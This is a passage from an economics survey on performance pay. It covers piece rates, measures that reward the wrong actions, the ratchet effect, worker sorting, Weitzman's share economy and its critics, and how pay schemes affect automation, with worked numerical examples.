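If a part is worth $4 and making one more displaces two minutes of checking worth $1.25 each, the best rate is $1.50 per part. If a minute of checking is worth more than $2, the formula gives a negative rate. But if doing more of one task makes the other easier, the best rate is above $4. Whether output pay suits a job therefore depends heavily on whether its counted and uncounted tasks compete, and theory alone cannot settle that for any job, including teaching.

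*Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) gives a reason why a piece rate might even improve quality. Workers often don't know how closely an employer can check their work. They may infer from the offer of a piece rate that the employer is good at spotting bad work, and so take more care. Laboratory and field experiments supported this explanation. The effect would probably weaken once workers saw faulty batches go unnoticed.

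### Measures that reward the wrong actions

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave an early description of the problem in his 1975 essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". According to *Incentives and Careers in Organizations* (Gibbons, 1996), the essay became a staple of business-school courses, but economists had no model that could express its idea until shortly before then.

Gibbons's survey gives several examples. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. Sears abolished the plan in 1992. At Dun & Bradstreet, salespeople earned commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription to its credit reports than the year before. Customers sued, alleging that salespeople had overstated their past usage to sell them larger subscriptions. Heinz gave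 division managers bonuses only if earnings rose, and the managers produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying early for services.

George Baker's 1992 model covers cases like these, in which a worker knows more than the employer about when effort is useful. Let θ be what a unit of effort is worth to the firm in a particular situation, and μ what it adds to the measure. The worker sees both before acting. With effort e costing e²/2 and a commission b on the measure, the worker chooses e = bμ. The commission that gives the largest total gain is

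b = average of (θ × μ) ÷ average of μ²

Suppose half the cars that come into a repair shop need work, and each unit of the mechanic's effort adds $10 to sales on any car. That effort is worth $10 to the shop on a car that needs work but nothing on a sound car, because the customer finds out and does not come back. The best commission is 50 per cent, and the average gain is $12.50 a car. If the shop could count only the repairs that customers needed, the best commission would be 100 per cent and the average gain $25.

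Now suppose effort adds $10 to sales only on sound cars, while on cars that need work it makes the repair better without raising the bill. On average, a unit of effort still adds $5 to the measure and is still worth $5 to the shop, as when the shop counts only needed repairs. But the best commission is zero, because effort raises the measure only when it is useless. In Baker's model, a good measure is one that effort raises more in situations where effort is worth more to the firm.

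Workers can also falsify a measure. In *Performance-Related Pay*, Bender and Skåtun distinguish avoidance from evasion, terms they borrow from taxation. Avoidance means withholding effort from parts of the job in a way that raises the measure without raising performance, as the machinist who skips checks does. Evasion means misreporting the measure or gaming it. An employer who discovers avoidance may simply pay less, while evasion can lead to dismissal or a court case. Holmström and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

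### What it costs to repair the measure

The obvious remedy is to inspect the parts and pay only for sound ones. The machinist would then go back to two hours of checking and put the extra effort into cutting, making 80 sound parts worth $320. Subtracting $20 for that effort leaves $300, which is $60 more than under the time wage, so inspection is worthwhile if it costs less than 75 cents a part.

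The inspector's salary may be the smaller part of the cost. Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010) point out in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* that when pay depends on a strict standard, managers and workers spend time arguing over who caused a fault instead of looking for its source. Workers also lose piece-rate income whenever they stop to suggest an improvement. If no suggestions come, managers cannot tell whether there was nothing to improve or nobody bothered.

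Holmström and Milgrom propose dividing jobs by how easy the work is to measure. One worker would cut parts for a piece rate, and another would look after the machines for a time wage. Factories long did something similar, paying production workers by the piece and making salaried inspectors and engineers responsible for quality. Helper and colleagues argue that this division wastes what workers learn by running a machine, which an engineer could find out only at great expense.

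Another option is for the worker to own the asset that neglect would damage. Holmström and Milgrom cite fast-food chains in which franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, while the managers of nearly identical company-owned outlets typically get no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects the outlet bears the loss in its value, so the chain can safely give franchisees a strong incentive to increase sales. But the franchisee also bears the risk that the outlet loses value for other reasons, and few machinists could afford to buy their machines.

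A team bonus such as gain-sharing rewards some of the work that counts of individual output miss, because helping a colleague or looking after a machine lowers the group's costs. But it weakens each person's incentive, as any even split does. Helper and colleagues think such weak incentives can be useful in factories that keep little stock, where workers can do harm by making more than the firm has orders for.

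Managers can also judge the whole job and award a bonus at their discretion. They can take account of things that nobody foresaw when the year began, though they may also favour their friends. A court cannot easily enforce a promise to reward good work, so the worker has to trust the firm to pay. Gibbons's survey gives a simple condition for that trust. If the worker would leave after a broken promise, the firm pays a bonus B as long as

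expected profit per period from keeping the worker ≥ interest rate × B

A firm that expects to make $2,000 a year from the relationship, at an interest rate of 10 per cent, would pay up to $20,000 to preserve it. If expected profit falls to $500 a year, the limit falls to $5,000, and a promised bonus of $10,000 is no longer credible. Gibbons suggests that the collapse of the junk-bond market may have ended the discretionary bonus plan at the investment bank First Boston in this way. Workers are therefore most likely to lose such bonuses when the firm's prospects worsen, even if they have worked well.

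Firms can combine counts of output with subjective judgement. At Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment known for its piece rates, about half of workers' pay came from a subjective bonus. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, found that a more accurate count can support such a bonus by making the relationship with workers more profitable, so the firm has more to lose if it breaks its promise to pay. A more accurate count can also undermine the bonus, because a firm that could manage well enough with the count alone has less to lose by breaking that promise.

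### The ratchet effect

Even an accurate measure can discourage effort if it shows the employer how much workers can produce. In the ratchet effect, workers hold back because they expect the employer to respond to high output by cutting the rate or raising the target.

Suppose the workshop takes a two-month order for new parts, each of which adds $6 to revenue. Full effort produces 6 parts an hour if the job is hard and 10 if it is easy. The worker learns which it is on the first day. The employer doesn't know, and thinks the job is twice as likely to be hard as easy. The worker could earn $24 an hour elsewhere for full effort, so the employer offers $4 a part, the lowest rate at which anyone would take the hard job.

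The job turns out to be easy. A worker who makes 10 parts an hour in the first month earns $40 an hour. The employer then knows the job is easy and cuts the rate from $4 a part to $2.40, so the same output earns $24 an hour in the second month. A worker who makes only 6 parts an hour in the first month earns $24 an hour but saves effort worth, say, $8 an hour. The employer learns nothing and keeps the rate at $4, because a lower rate would drive the worker away if the job were hard. In the second month, the worker has no future rate to protect, so makes 10 parts an hour and earns $40 an hour.

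The table adds up the two hourly figures, counting saved effort as part of the worker's gain.

| Outcome | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, then a rate cut | $40 + $24 = $64 | $20 + $36 = $56 |
| Holding back in the first month | $32 + $40 = $72 | $12 + $20 = $32 |
| Full effort and a fixed rate | $40 + $40 = $80 | $20 + $20 = $40 |

Both sides would do better if the worker gave full effort and the rate stayed fixed than if the worker held back. But once the second month arrives, the employer makes $36 an hour by cutting the rate and only $20 by keeping it. The worker can foresee this, and so holds back. *When Piece Rates Work* (Huberman, 1995) describes the same three outcomes in early cotton mills, with each side ranking them as it does here.

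Gibbons (1987), in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes*, proves that if the employer can see neither how hard the job is nor how hard the worker tries, and neither side can commit to its future behaviour, no pay scheme, piece-rate or otherwise, will stop workers from restricting output. This is partly because workers are free to quit. In the workshop, the employer could offer slightly more than $8 an hour extra in the first month to anyone who makes 10 parts an hour, which would make it worthwhile to reveal that the job is easy. But a worker on a hard job might strain to reach 10, collect the extra money and quit before the second month.

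Employers have often promised not to cut piece rates. Dan Clawson's review of many case studies, cited in Gibbons's survey, concluded that "every employer did cut prices" despite such promises. Some of these employers may have been sincere, but Huberman explains how competition can force them to cut rates. Once workers have mastered a new technique, a rival, perhaps a former employee, can teach it to others and pay them less per piece from the start. An employer who still pays the old rate then has higher costs than the rival.

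Competition for workers, by contrast, can protect them. *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Second-Hand Workers*, by MacLeod and Kanemoto, considers workers who hide their own ability rather than the ease of the job. A fruit picker who turns out to be fast is worth more to every farm in the district, so a farm that cuts the picker's rate will lose the picker to another. But a machinist who reveals that one workshop's part is easy to make does not become worth more to other employers. MacLeod and Kanemoto suggest that this difference may explain why piece rates are more common in farm work and sales than in manufacturing. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which substantial ratchet effects almost disappeared after the researchers introduced competition in the labour market.

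The usual remedy is a long-term guarantee of the rate. If nobody can enforce it, the employer must expect enough future business to make cutting the rate unprofitable. Suppose a cut gains the workshop $16 an hour for one month but leads workers to hold back on every later job, costing it $8 an hour in each later month. Ignoring interest, the employer keeps the promise only if the work has at least a two-in-three chance of continuing from each month to the next.

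In the nineteenth century, Lancashire's cotton spinners and mill owners found a stronger guarantee against rate cuts by negotiating public lists of piece rates for whole districts. These rates moved by only 5 to 10 per cent with the state of trade, and the two main lists set the earnings of 75 per cent of the county's spinners. According to Gibbons's survey, other firms punished those that cut rates, which removed the threat of being undercut by a neighbour. But Huberman finds that the lists depended on a particular way of organising work, which made it difficult to switch to ring spinning, a rival technology.

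A guarantee also locks in any mistake in the original rate. If the workshop promises $4 a part for five years and the job proves easy, it overpays by $1.60 a part. Firms that frequently change products must instead negotiate a new rate each time. Helper and colleagues note that experienced workers may avoid new products while the rates for them are uncertain, even though these workers are best able to solve early production problems.

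### Improvements that workers keep to themselves

Workers sometimes discover better methods that their employer doesn't know about. Suppose the machinist on $2.40 a part builds a clamp that raises output from 10 parts an hour to 15. At the old rate, pay would rise from $24 to $36 an hour. If the employer responds by cutting the rate to $1.60, pay returns to $24. By hiding the clamp, the machinist can make the usual 10 parts in 40 minutes and rest for the other 20.

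Lorne Carmichael and Bentley MacLeod's *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect* (2000) argues that workers in a competitive environment will inevitably keep such ideas to themselves. A firm may want to reward the inventor by keeping the old rate, but its rivals can copy the clamp without paying that rate. Where competition is weaker, a firm can use piece rates to get workers' cooperation. The paper's examples are Lancashire spinning and Lincoln Electric.

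A time wage removes the fear of a rate cut, but workers may still fear for their jobs if an improvement lets fewer people do the work. Carmichael and MacLeod (1993), in *Multiskilling, Technical Change and the Japanese Firm*, attribute much of the cooperation with new techniques in large Japanese firms to training in more than one job. A worker with other skills can move elsewhere in the firm when an improvement makes a task unnecessary. In their model, wages are then attached to the worker rather than the job. The firm must pay for training that may go unused, and the model also produces a division between permanent and temporary workers.

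### Who takes the job and who leaves

A pay scheme can change a firm's output without changing how hard anyone works. Suppose five workers make 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 parts an hour, and each part is worth $4. Competition forces employers to pay out everything they earn. If all five work for employers who pay an hourly wage and can't tell how productive each worker is, each receives the value of the average output, $32 an hour.

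Now other employers start to count each worker's output, at a cost of $5 per worker-hour, and pay $4 a part less that cost.

| Parts an hour | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay on the piece rate | $11 | $19 | $27 | $35 | $43 |

The two fastest workers can earn more than $32, so they leave. The other three average 6 parts an hour, which supports a time wage of only $24. The worker who makes 8 then leaves to earn $27 at the piece rate, and the time wage falls to $20. The two slowest stay because the piece rate would pay them less. The only employer still paying a time wage can therefore end up with the least productive workers, even if it did not hire badly.

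Edward Lazear studied this kind of sorting in 1986. According to Bender and Skåtun, his reasons why some workers stay on salaries include the cost of measuring output and the lower quality of workers who take salaried jobs. In the example, the cost of counting keeps the two slowest workers on the time wage. If counting were free, the worker who makes 6 parts could earn $24 on the piece rate and would leave the time wage too.

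Workers on the piece rate average 10 parts an hour and those on the time wage average 5, although nobody's effort has changed. Together the five workers still make 40 parts an hour, but their employers now spend $15 an hour on counting parts. Sorting can therefore benefit the fast workers while leaving the five worse off in total. It creates value only if it also has some other effect, such as moving people to jobs where their speed matters.

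Workers' tolerance for risk, as well as their speed, affects which kind of pay they choose. A fast worker who cannot afford a bad month may prefer the time wage, and a slower one who minds risk less may take the piece rate. Output pay can also keep workers from leaving. According to Gibbons's survey, high cotton prices at harvest started bidding wars for labour in the American South. Wage hands could leave for a better offer, but those working for a share of the crop would have lost that share by leaving.

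Lemieux, MacLeod and Parent (2009), in *Performance Pay and Wage Inequality*, used a long-running survey of American households to compare jobs with and without bonuses, commissions or piece rates. In jobs with these forms of pay, earnings followed workers' productive characteristics more closely, including characteristics the survey did not record directly. Fast workers would need this link to gain by moving to such jobs, but it does not show that they moved. Bender and Skåtun report more direct evidence of sorting. Workers on performance-related pay earn substantially more than those on fixed pay, but the gap shrinks considerably once researchers account for differences between the workers.

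An employer can use selection deliberately by letting workers choose their contract. If the workshop offered the five workers either $20 an hour or the piece rate, the three fastest would choose the piece rate. The employer would not need to know anyone's speed beforehand and would have to count output only for those three. The slowest workers would lose the $12 an hour that pooling with faster colleagues had given them. Workers who choose the piece rate also reveal that they are fast, so if the employer can later cut the rate or raise the target, fast workers may choose the time wage to hide their speed.

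## The theory of sharing revenue or profit with all workers

Sharing revenue or profit avoids the need to measure each worker's output, but it gives workers in a large firm little reason to work harder. Martin Weitzman argued for sharing on the grounds that it would make firms want to employ more people, rather than that it would increase effort.

Weitzman developed the idea in articles and a 1984 book, *The Share Economy*, when Western governments were struggling to keep both unemployment and inflation low. In *Profit Sharing as Macroeconomic Policy*, he blames the time wage for this problem. Firms promise workers a fixed sum before knowing how much money they will have to pay it. When sales fall, senior workers still get the full sum and junior ones lose their jobs. A 1985 *New York Times* editorial called his alternative the "best idea since Keynes".

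### The hiring rule

Weitzman (1986), in *Macroeconomic Implications of Profit Sharing*, gives the pay formula. A firm with L workers has revenue R. Each worker receives a base wage ω, plus an equal part of a share λ of what remains after base wages:

W = ω + λ(R − ωL) ÷ L

Subtracting everyone's pay from revenue leaves the firm with

R − WL = (1 − λ)(R − ωL)

If one more worker adds R' to revenue, the firm's profit changes by

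(1 − λ)(R' − ω)

As long as λ is below 1, this is positive whenever the extra worker brings in more than the base wage, so the firm hires until R' equals ω for any such λ. A larger share reduces the firm's gain from each hire but never turns a gain into a loss. Weitzman explains that, for the employer, the switch is like a lower wage combined with a tax on profit, and a tax on profit doesn't change which hires are profitable. The base wage has to be lower than the old time wage, because a firm that adds a profit share on top of an unchanged wage has no reason to hire more workers.

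Weitzman's example is a car-maker that pays $24 an hour. It hires until an extra hour of labour brings in $24. The average hour brings in $36, which also has to cover overheads, capital and profit. The workers then agree to take two thirds of average revenue instead of the wage. Two thirds of $36 is $24, so at first nobody's pay changes. But an extra hour of labour that brings in $24 now adds only $16 to total pay, and the firm keeps the other $8. The firm gained nothing from that extra hour under the fixed wage, so it now wants to hire many more workers.

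The newcomer earns almost $24 rather than $16, because everyone gets the same pay, and the $8 difference comes out of colleagues' pay. In a plant with 1,000 workers, a single hire lowers each colleague's pay by less than a cent an hour. If the plant hires 100 people who each bring in $24, pay drops to $23.27, while the amount left for the firm rises from $12,000 an hour to $12,800.

The car-maker's contract is an extreme case because it has no base wage. All the contracts in the table pay $24 an hour when average revenue is $36.

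| Contract | Added to the pay bill by a worker who brings in $24 | The firm hires until an extra worker brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Time wage of $24 | $24 | $24 |
| Base wage of $19.20 and two sevenths of profit | $20.57 | $19.20 |
| Base wage of $12 and half of profit | $18 | $12 |
| Base wage of $12 and a third of revenue | $20 | $18 |
| Two thirds of revenue | $16 | $0 |

The third and fourth contracts have the same base wage, but the firm stops hiring sooner under the revenue share. The firm pays the newcomer's $12 out of the two thirds of revenue that it keeps, so the newcomer must bring in at least $18. The size of the share therefore affects hiring when workers share revenue, as the economist Russell Cooper noted in a published comment on Weitzman's paper.

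Suppose a slump cuts the revenue from every hour of work by 15 per cent, so that an extra worker brings in $20.40. A firm paying the time wage loses $3.60 an hour on that worker and starts laying people off. A firm with the $19.20 base wage still gains by keeping everyone, and pay falls to $22.46. If revenue fell by more than 20 per cent, this firm would lay people off too. Weitzman (1988), in *Comment on "Can the Share Economy Conquer Stagflation?"*, makes the general point that the more pay depends on sharing, the larger the shock firms can absorb without layoffs.

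### Why one firm would not switch alone

Apart from Japan, Korea and Taiwan, where bonuses make up a large part of pay, few economies have come close to what Weitzman wanted. His explanation is that if the car-maker switches while other employers still pay $24, each hire lowers the pay of its existing workers, who can earn more elsewhere. They have good reason to oppose the change, and the firm would find it hard to attract new workers.

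The result is different if many firms switch at once during a period of unemployment. The people they hire spend their pay, partly on cars, and the firms cut prices to sell the extra output. With P for the price level and Y for output, what a worker's pay can buy in Weitzman's model is

W ÷ P = (1 − λ) × ω ÷ P + λ × Y ÷ L

Lower prices raise the first term. The second depends on output per worker, which does not fall in the model because each firm spreads a fixed number of overhead staff over more production. Workers who already had jobs are therefore better off despite the dilution. This would not be guaranteed in an industry where output per worker fell as firms expanded.

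A firm that adopts sharing helps unemployed people and the businesses they buy from, but none of them pay the firm for this benefit, which Weitzman compares to clean air. He therefore proposed tax relief, which Britain later tried. In his American version, workers would pay the lower capital-gains rate on the shared part of their earnings, up to a limit. He calculated that even a substantial tax cut would pay for itself if it reduced unemployment by one percentage point, and that each further point would improve the federal budget by about $30 billion.

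### Workers who could block hiring

Critics expected existing workers to keep newcomers out to avoid diluting their own shares. Weitzman would have granted the tax relief only where the union and the employer agreed to drop restrictions on hiring. He also thought the conflict would fade once sharing was widespread. Few unemployed people would be left to hire, so firms would grow slowly, and workers would gain more by raising profits than by opposing the occasional recruit.

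His fallback argument is more convincing. Even if workers blocked all new hiring, sharing would still reduce layoffs in a recession, and he could not imagine a union pressing an employer to lay off its members. But senior workers may not object very strongly to layoffs. In the slump example, each worker who leaves had been earning $22.46 an hour but adding only $20.40 to revenue. Because the firm bears part of the lost revenue, the remaining workers gain $2.91 an hour between them.

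Weitzman therefore insisted that employers keep control of how many people they employ. He thought worker cooperatives would hire too few. Suppose the car-maker's workers owned the plant and divided all its revenue, each getting $36 an hour. A new member who brought in $30 an hour would reduce everyone's income, so they would not admit one. But they would gain by hiring the same person as a non-member for a wage of $24. Weitzman, following the Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, thought this was why successful cooperatives tend to turn into ordinary companies.

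### Who bears the risk

Economists objected that sharing moves risk from shareholders to workers, who cannot spread it over many firms. Weitzman replied that this is true for a senior worker with a secure job but not for workers as a whole, whose largest income risk is unemployment. He argued that sharing replaces the loss of entire jobs with small transfers between workers at different firms. His reply depends on sharing reducing unemployment, because otherwise workers would take on extra risk without gaining job security.

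Cooper (1985), in *Sharing Some Thoughts on Weitzman's The Share Economy*, builds a model for comparing both risks. It has two industries, each with a few large firms, and the owners and workers in each spend part of their income on the other's product. Under fixed wages, if owners in one industry have less to spend, firms in the other lay off workers, who then buy less from the first industry, and its sales fall further.

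If the firms in the first industry adopt sharing, they keep everyone employed after a small shock, and the price of their product falls instead. The second industry still loses sales, because people in the first have less income. Sharing therefore changes how the shock spreads but doesn't stop it. A high enough share makes output in the second industry steadier if owners spend a larger fraction of their income on that industry than workers do, and less steady if they spend a smaller fraction.

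Cooper found one share of revenue at which nobody does worse than under fixed wages and some people do better, provided all the firms in the first industry adopt it. With F firms, the share is (F − 1) ÷ F, or two thirds with three firms, as in Weitzman's example. If spending on cars falls by 10 per cent, firms paying a fixed wage keep the price of a car unchanged and lay off one worker in ten, while the others still earn $24 an hour. Under sharing, the price falls by 10 per cent and every worker earns $21.60. Car workers, counting the unemployed, average $21.60 under both systems, and profits fall by the same amount under both. People in the second industry gain from sharing because cars are cheaper.

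Cooper assumes that every worker is equally likely to be laid off. If firms lay off their newest workers first, a senior worker loses $2.40 an hour under sharing and nothing under the wage. Alan Blinder of Princeton University, a supporter of Weitzman, thought this was the main reason sharing doesn't arise in a free market. He pointed out that the tax relief would have to be permanent, because senior workers would always want to go back to wages.

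Lacivita's *Implementing the share economy* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When workers dislike risk, firms and most workers do better under wages, even if every firm switches at the same time. The government would therefore have to keep paying firms to stay in the system, even after solving the problem that no firm wants to go first.

To remove most of the risk, Blinder suggested that each firm tie the wage it pays to the price of its own product and pay the money into a common fund. The fund would pay workers according to the average price across all firms. If a firm's price fell by 10 per cent while average prices stayed the same, it would pay in $21.60 an hour, but its workers would still draw $24. Firms would have a reason to keep people on in bad times, and workers would have a steady income. Firms could cheat by understating their prices, though Blinder thought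 unions and statisticians could manage this.

### The same long run

Over time, workers move to the firms that pay best, so every firm has to offer the going rate, however it divides pay between base wage and share. Weitzman accepts that long-run employment is the same as under wages. He gives a similar answer to the objection that sharing discourages investment, since pay terms can adjust during the life of a machine. William Nordhaus of Yale University thought the lack of a long-run effect on employment undermined the proposal. *Can the Share Economy Conquer Stagflation?* (Nordhaus, 1988) argues that Weitzman's case requires firms always to want more workers than they can get, and disputes this using a range of labour market models. It concludes that widespread sharing is unlikely to improve economic performance.

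Weitzman answered with a parable about two kingdoms that live by fishing from privately owned lakes. Each January, the lake owners in Old Lakeland fix a money wage for the year. In New Lakeland, they instead fix the workers' share of the catch's value. While the world price of fish stays steady, the two kingdoms employ and pay people identically. When the price drops one summer, some workers in Old Lakeland cost more than they bring in, so the owners lay them off. In New Lakeland, pay falls with the price and everyone keeps fishing.

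The workers of New Lakeland stay because the price has fallen at every lake, so none of them can earn more elsewhere. If only one lake were in trouble, its workers would move to another. Weitzman considers this a better way for workers to leave a failing firm, because they leave for higher pay instead of losing their jobs and then searching. In the published discussion of the 1986 paper, Robert Hall of Stanford University warned that stabilising employment can go too far, because some shocks should move people between jobs.

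Cooper suspected that sharing was only a "back-door" way to restore the flexible wages excluded by the model's assumptions. In the earlier slump example, a fully flexible wage would fall to $20.40, which is what an extra worker brings in. Under the contract with a $19.20 base wage, pay falls only to $22.46. Weitzman used this kind of difference to argue that sharing is not wage flexibility in disguise. Cooper replied that the outcome is the same as flexible wages plus a transfer of profit to workers, here $2.06 an hour. Both descriptions fit the numbers. The practical question is why wages don't fall in recessions, and whether the same forces would keep workers from accepting a variable share. Neither economist had a model that explained this. Weitzman agreed that one would be desirable but did not think reform should wait for it.

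Another challenge came from Lawrence Summers of Harvard University, who pointed out that owners of capital already receive all of the profit, yet machines stand idle about as often as workers do. Weitzman answered that a machine needs a certain number of operators, so it stops when they are laid off. Summers was not persuaded, and the answer suggests a limit to sharing. If the steel in a car cost more than the car would sell for, a firm would stop production however it paid its workers.

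Weitzman also argued that sharing might reduce long-term unemployment, depending on its cause. It would help if recessions leave people out of work for so long that they lose their skills, because fewer people would lose their jobs. It would also help if unions push up pay but leave hiring to managers. It would make no difference if unemployment persists because firms pay high wages to discourage slacking or because benefits are generous.

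### Owning the machines

Weitzman wanted to stop firms from employing too few people in recessions, but Richard Freeman, a labour economist at Harvard, is concerned that they may need fewer people permanently. *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work and Earn More* (Freeman, 2018) sets out three "laws of robo-economics": machines become better substitutes for people over time; they become cheaper, which pushes down wages wherever people compete with them; and the effect on incomes therefore depends on who owns the machines. If a machine can do a $24-an-hour job for $15, the firm's owners gain $9 an hour, while the worker loses the job or has to accept $15 to keep it.

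Freeman's solution is for workers to own part of the capital that replaces them, an idea he had already proposed in IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world*. He recommends profit sharing and gain-sharing along with employee ownership. A profit share normally ends with the job, but shares in the company continue to pay after a machine has taken over the work, when the worker most needs the income.

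In 2014, about 45 per cent of American private-sector workers owned shares or options in their employer or received a profit or gain share, but most of these stakes were small. Among workers with a profit share, the median was $2,000, about 5 per cent of salary. The median shareholding was worth $10,000, and Freeman calculates that if it grew by 5 per cent a year, it would add about 1 per cent to pay. At the same rate of return, a worker would need $900,000 of shares, 90 times the median holding, to replace a salary of $45,000.

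With larger holdings, workers would lose more of their savings along with their jobs if the employer failed. Freeman cites an estimate that workers should keep no more than 10 to 15 per cent of their wealth in their own firm. He thinks this limit may be too cautious, because in national surveys between 2002 and 2014, 2.3 per cent of employee-owners had been laid off, compared with 9.9 per cent of workers at firms without employee ownership. But firms that are already stable may be more likely to offer shares. Freeman expects smaller benefits at firms that adopt employee ownership only because of new tax incentives.

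He also concedes that extending these schemes might add only about 5 per cent to median income, which would not make up for a large fall in wages. He therefore wants workers and citizens to own more of the whole economy, through pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest public money. Norway's fund held about $193,000 per citizen in 2017. A 5 per cent return would be $9,650 a year, though Norway uses its fund mainly to support government spending. Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend, but in 2016 the governor cut it by half, to about $1,000 each, to reduce a budget deficit. Both funds were built on oil revenue, and most governments would need another source of money. Freeman suggests looking for ways to earn income from publicly funded research. He wants to start while firms still need people to put AI to work, before ownership becomes even more concentrated.

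Workers who own their firm may welcome machines more readily than they welcome new colleagues. In American Compass' *Don't Rage Against the Machines, Own Them*, Michael Quarrey, a vice-president of the manufacturer Web Industries, says he could name employee-owners who love robots because they "will work all night and they don't take any profit-sharing". Unlike a new colleague, a robot adds to the firm's revenue without adding to the number of people who divide it.

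## The theory of whether output pay encourages automation

An employer considering a machine compares its cost with the labour cost it would save. That saving can be larger or smaller under output pay than under a time wage. It also depends on whether the employer is buying a replacing machine, which does the task without the worker, or an assisting tool, which lets the worker produce more per hour.

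### Machines and tools in the workshop

In the workshop, the fast worker makes 10 parts an hour, the slow worker makes 6, and each part adds $4 to revenue. Suppose a machine that replaces workers can make the same parts for $3 each. At the time wage of $24 an hour, the employer pays $2.40 in labour for each part the fast worker makes and $4 for each part the slow worker makes, so the machine displaces only the slow worker. At a piece rate of $2.40, both workers cost less than the machine, so both stay. At a piece rate of $4, which pays workers the full value of their output, the machine displaces both.

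The table gives the employer's hourly saving from a machine that replaces a worker, at two prices. The last column gives the gain from a tool that doubles the fast worker's output, before subtracting the tool's cost and assuming all the extra parts sell.

| Pay | Machine at $3 a part | Machine at $2 a part | Tool for the fast worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time wage of $24 | Displaces the slow worker, saves $6 | Displaces both, saves $16 | $40 |
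| Piece rate of $2.40 | Displaces nobody | Displaces both, saves $6.40 | $16 |
| Piece rate of $4 | Displaces both, saves $16 | Displaces both, saves $32 | $0 |

A piece rate can therefore protect jobs or endanger them, depending on its level. The $2.40 rate protects the slow worker's job only because it cuts their pay from $24 to $14.40 an hour. This may still be better for the worker than dismissal. If their next best option is worth $12 an hour, replacing them under the time wage saves the employer $6 an hour and costs the worker $12.

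Irregular orders also make piece workers cheaper relative to machines. Suppose the employer rents a machine for $18 an hour to make the slow worker's six parts, and there are no orders for a quarter of the time. The machine still costs $18 an hour and the time wage is still $24, so replacing a worker on a time wage still saves $6 an hour. But the slow worker's piece-rate earnings fall from $14.40 to an average of $10.80 an hour, so the machine now costs $7.20 an hour more than that worker, up from $3.60.

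The form of pay affects who would buy the assisting tool. Suppose it costs $20 an hour and adds $40 an hour to revenue, so it is worth having. An employer paying $2.40 a part won't buy it, because $24 of the added revenue goes to the worker and only $16 is left. The worker would do better to buy it, since the extra $24 is more than the tool costs. A worker on a time wage would not buy it, because producing more would not raise their pay.

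If orders are limited to the usual 16 parts an hour, the fast worker can fill them all with the tool. Under the time wage, the employer can then dismiss the slow worker and save $24, so a tool that assists one worker replaces the other. At either piece rate, the employer pays for 16 parts no matter who makes them, so dismissing a worker saves nothing.

Some tools save materials but slow the work down. If a tool cuts the fast worker's output from 10 parts an hour to 9 but raises the value of each part from $4 to $5, the workshop earns $45 an hour instead of $40. But the worker, who is paid $2.40 a part, loses $2.40 an hour by using the tool and so has a reason to resist it. Workers in Pakistani football factories resisted a tool of this kind.

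### Wage floors and rate cuts

When a machine can make parts for $2 each, workers paid $2.40 per part can keep their jobs if they accept $2. The fast worker then earns $20 an hour and the slow worker $12. If both were paid the same hourly wage instead, it would have to fall to $12 for both to compete with the machine.

A minimum wage limits how far this can go. With a floor of $15 an hour, the slow worker's parts cost at least $2.50 each, so the $2 machine displaces the slow worker while the fast worker stays at the lower rate. In general, under an hourly floor, the lowest labour cost a worker can offer per part is

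minimum hourly wage ÷ parts per hour

For the fast worker, this is $1.50. The floor therefore exposes slow workers to replacement first, as a time wage does. The British "fair rate" would not, because it depends on the speed of an average worker. The workshop's average is 8 parts an hour, so with a $15 minimum the fair rate would be $2.25 a part for both workers, and replacing either with a machine would become worthwhile at the same cost per part.

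Rate cuts also change who benefits from the tool. If the employer responds to the doubled output by halving the $2.40 rate, the worker goes back to earning $24 an hour and the employer gains the full $40 before paying for the tool, as under the time wage. The employer then has a reason to buy the tool, but the worker has no reason to reveal how much it helps, which is the ratchet effect again. A smaller cut could benefit both, provided both trust that the new rate will last. At $1.80 a part, the worker earns $36 an hour, $12 more than before, and the employer gains $8 after paying $20 for the tool.

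### What a machine saves under a share contract

Profit sharing changes the comparison because part of each worker's pay comes out of profit. Take a firm with revenue R, L workers on a base wage ω, and M machines that each do one worker's job at a cost of c an hour. If the firm deducts the cost of machines before it shares profit, and the workers together receive a fraction λ of what remains, the firm keeps

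(1 − λ)(R − ωL − cM)

Replacing one worker with a machine, with output unchanged, lowers L by one and raises M by one. The firm gains

(1 − λ)(ω − c)

A firm that shares profits with its workers gains from replacing one with a machine only if the machine costs less than the worker's base wage. The worker's profit share does not affect the comparison. The low base wage that makes a firm eager to hire in Weitzman's theory therefore also makes it reluctant to replace workers with machines.

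Under the workshop's profit share, each worker gets a base wage of $16 an hour and the two split half of the remaining profit, which brings their pay to $24 each. A machine that makes the slow worker's six parts for $3 each costs $18 an hour. The employer would save $6 an hour by installing it under the time wage, but would lose $1 under the profit share, because the machine costs $2 more than the base wage and the employer bears half of that. At $2 a part, the machine costs $12 an hour and the employer would replace the slow worker, but would gain only $2 an hour, compared with $12 under the time wage. The fast worker would stay, because matching that worker's output with the same machine would cost $20 an hour, more than the base wage.

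When the $12 machine takes over, the fast worker's pay rises from $24 to $34, because one person now receives the entire workers' share. Hiring another worker shrinks colleagues' shares, while replacing one with a machine enlarges them. Weitzman blamed workers' resistance to labour-saving technology on the wage system, which gives them no direct stake in the firm's profits. Profit sharing could reduce that resistance among workers who expect to keep their jobs, but those who don't would have even more to lose.

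The result also depends on the wording of the contract. The table shows the most the employer would pay per hour for a machine that does one worker's job. Every contract in it initially pays each worker $24 and leaves the employer $16.

| Contract | Highest hourly machine cost the employer would accept |
|---|---|
| Time wage | $24 |
| Base wage and half of profit to the workers together, machine costs deducted first | $16 |
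| The same, but machine costs not deducted | $8 |
| Base wage and a quarter of profit to each worker, machine costs deducted first | $26.67 |
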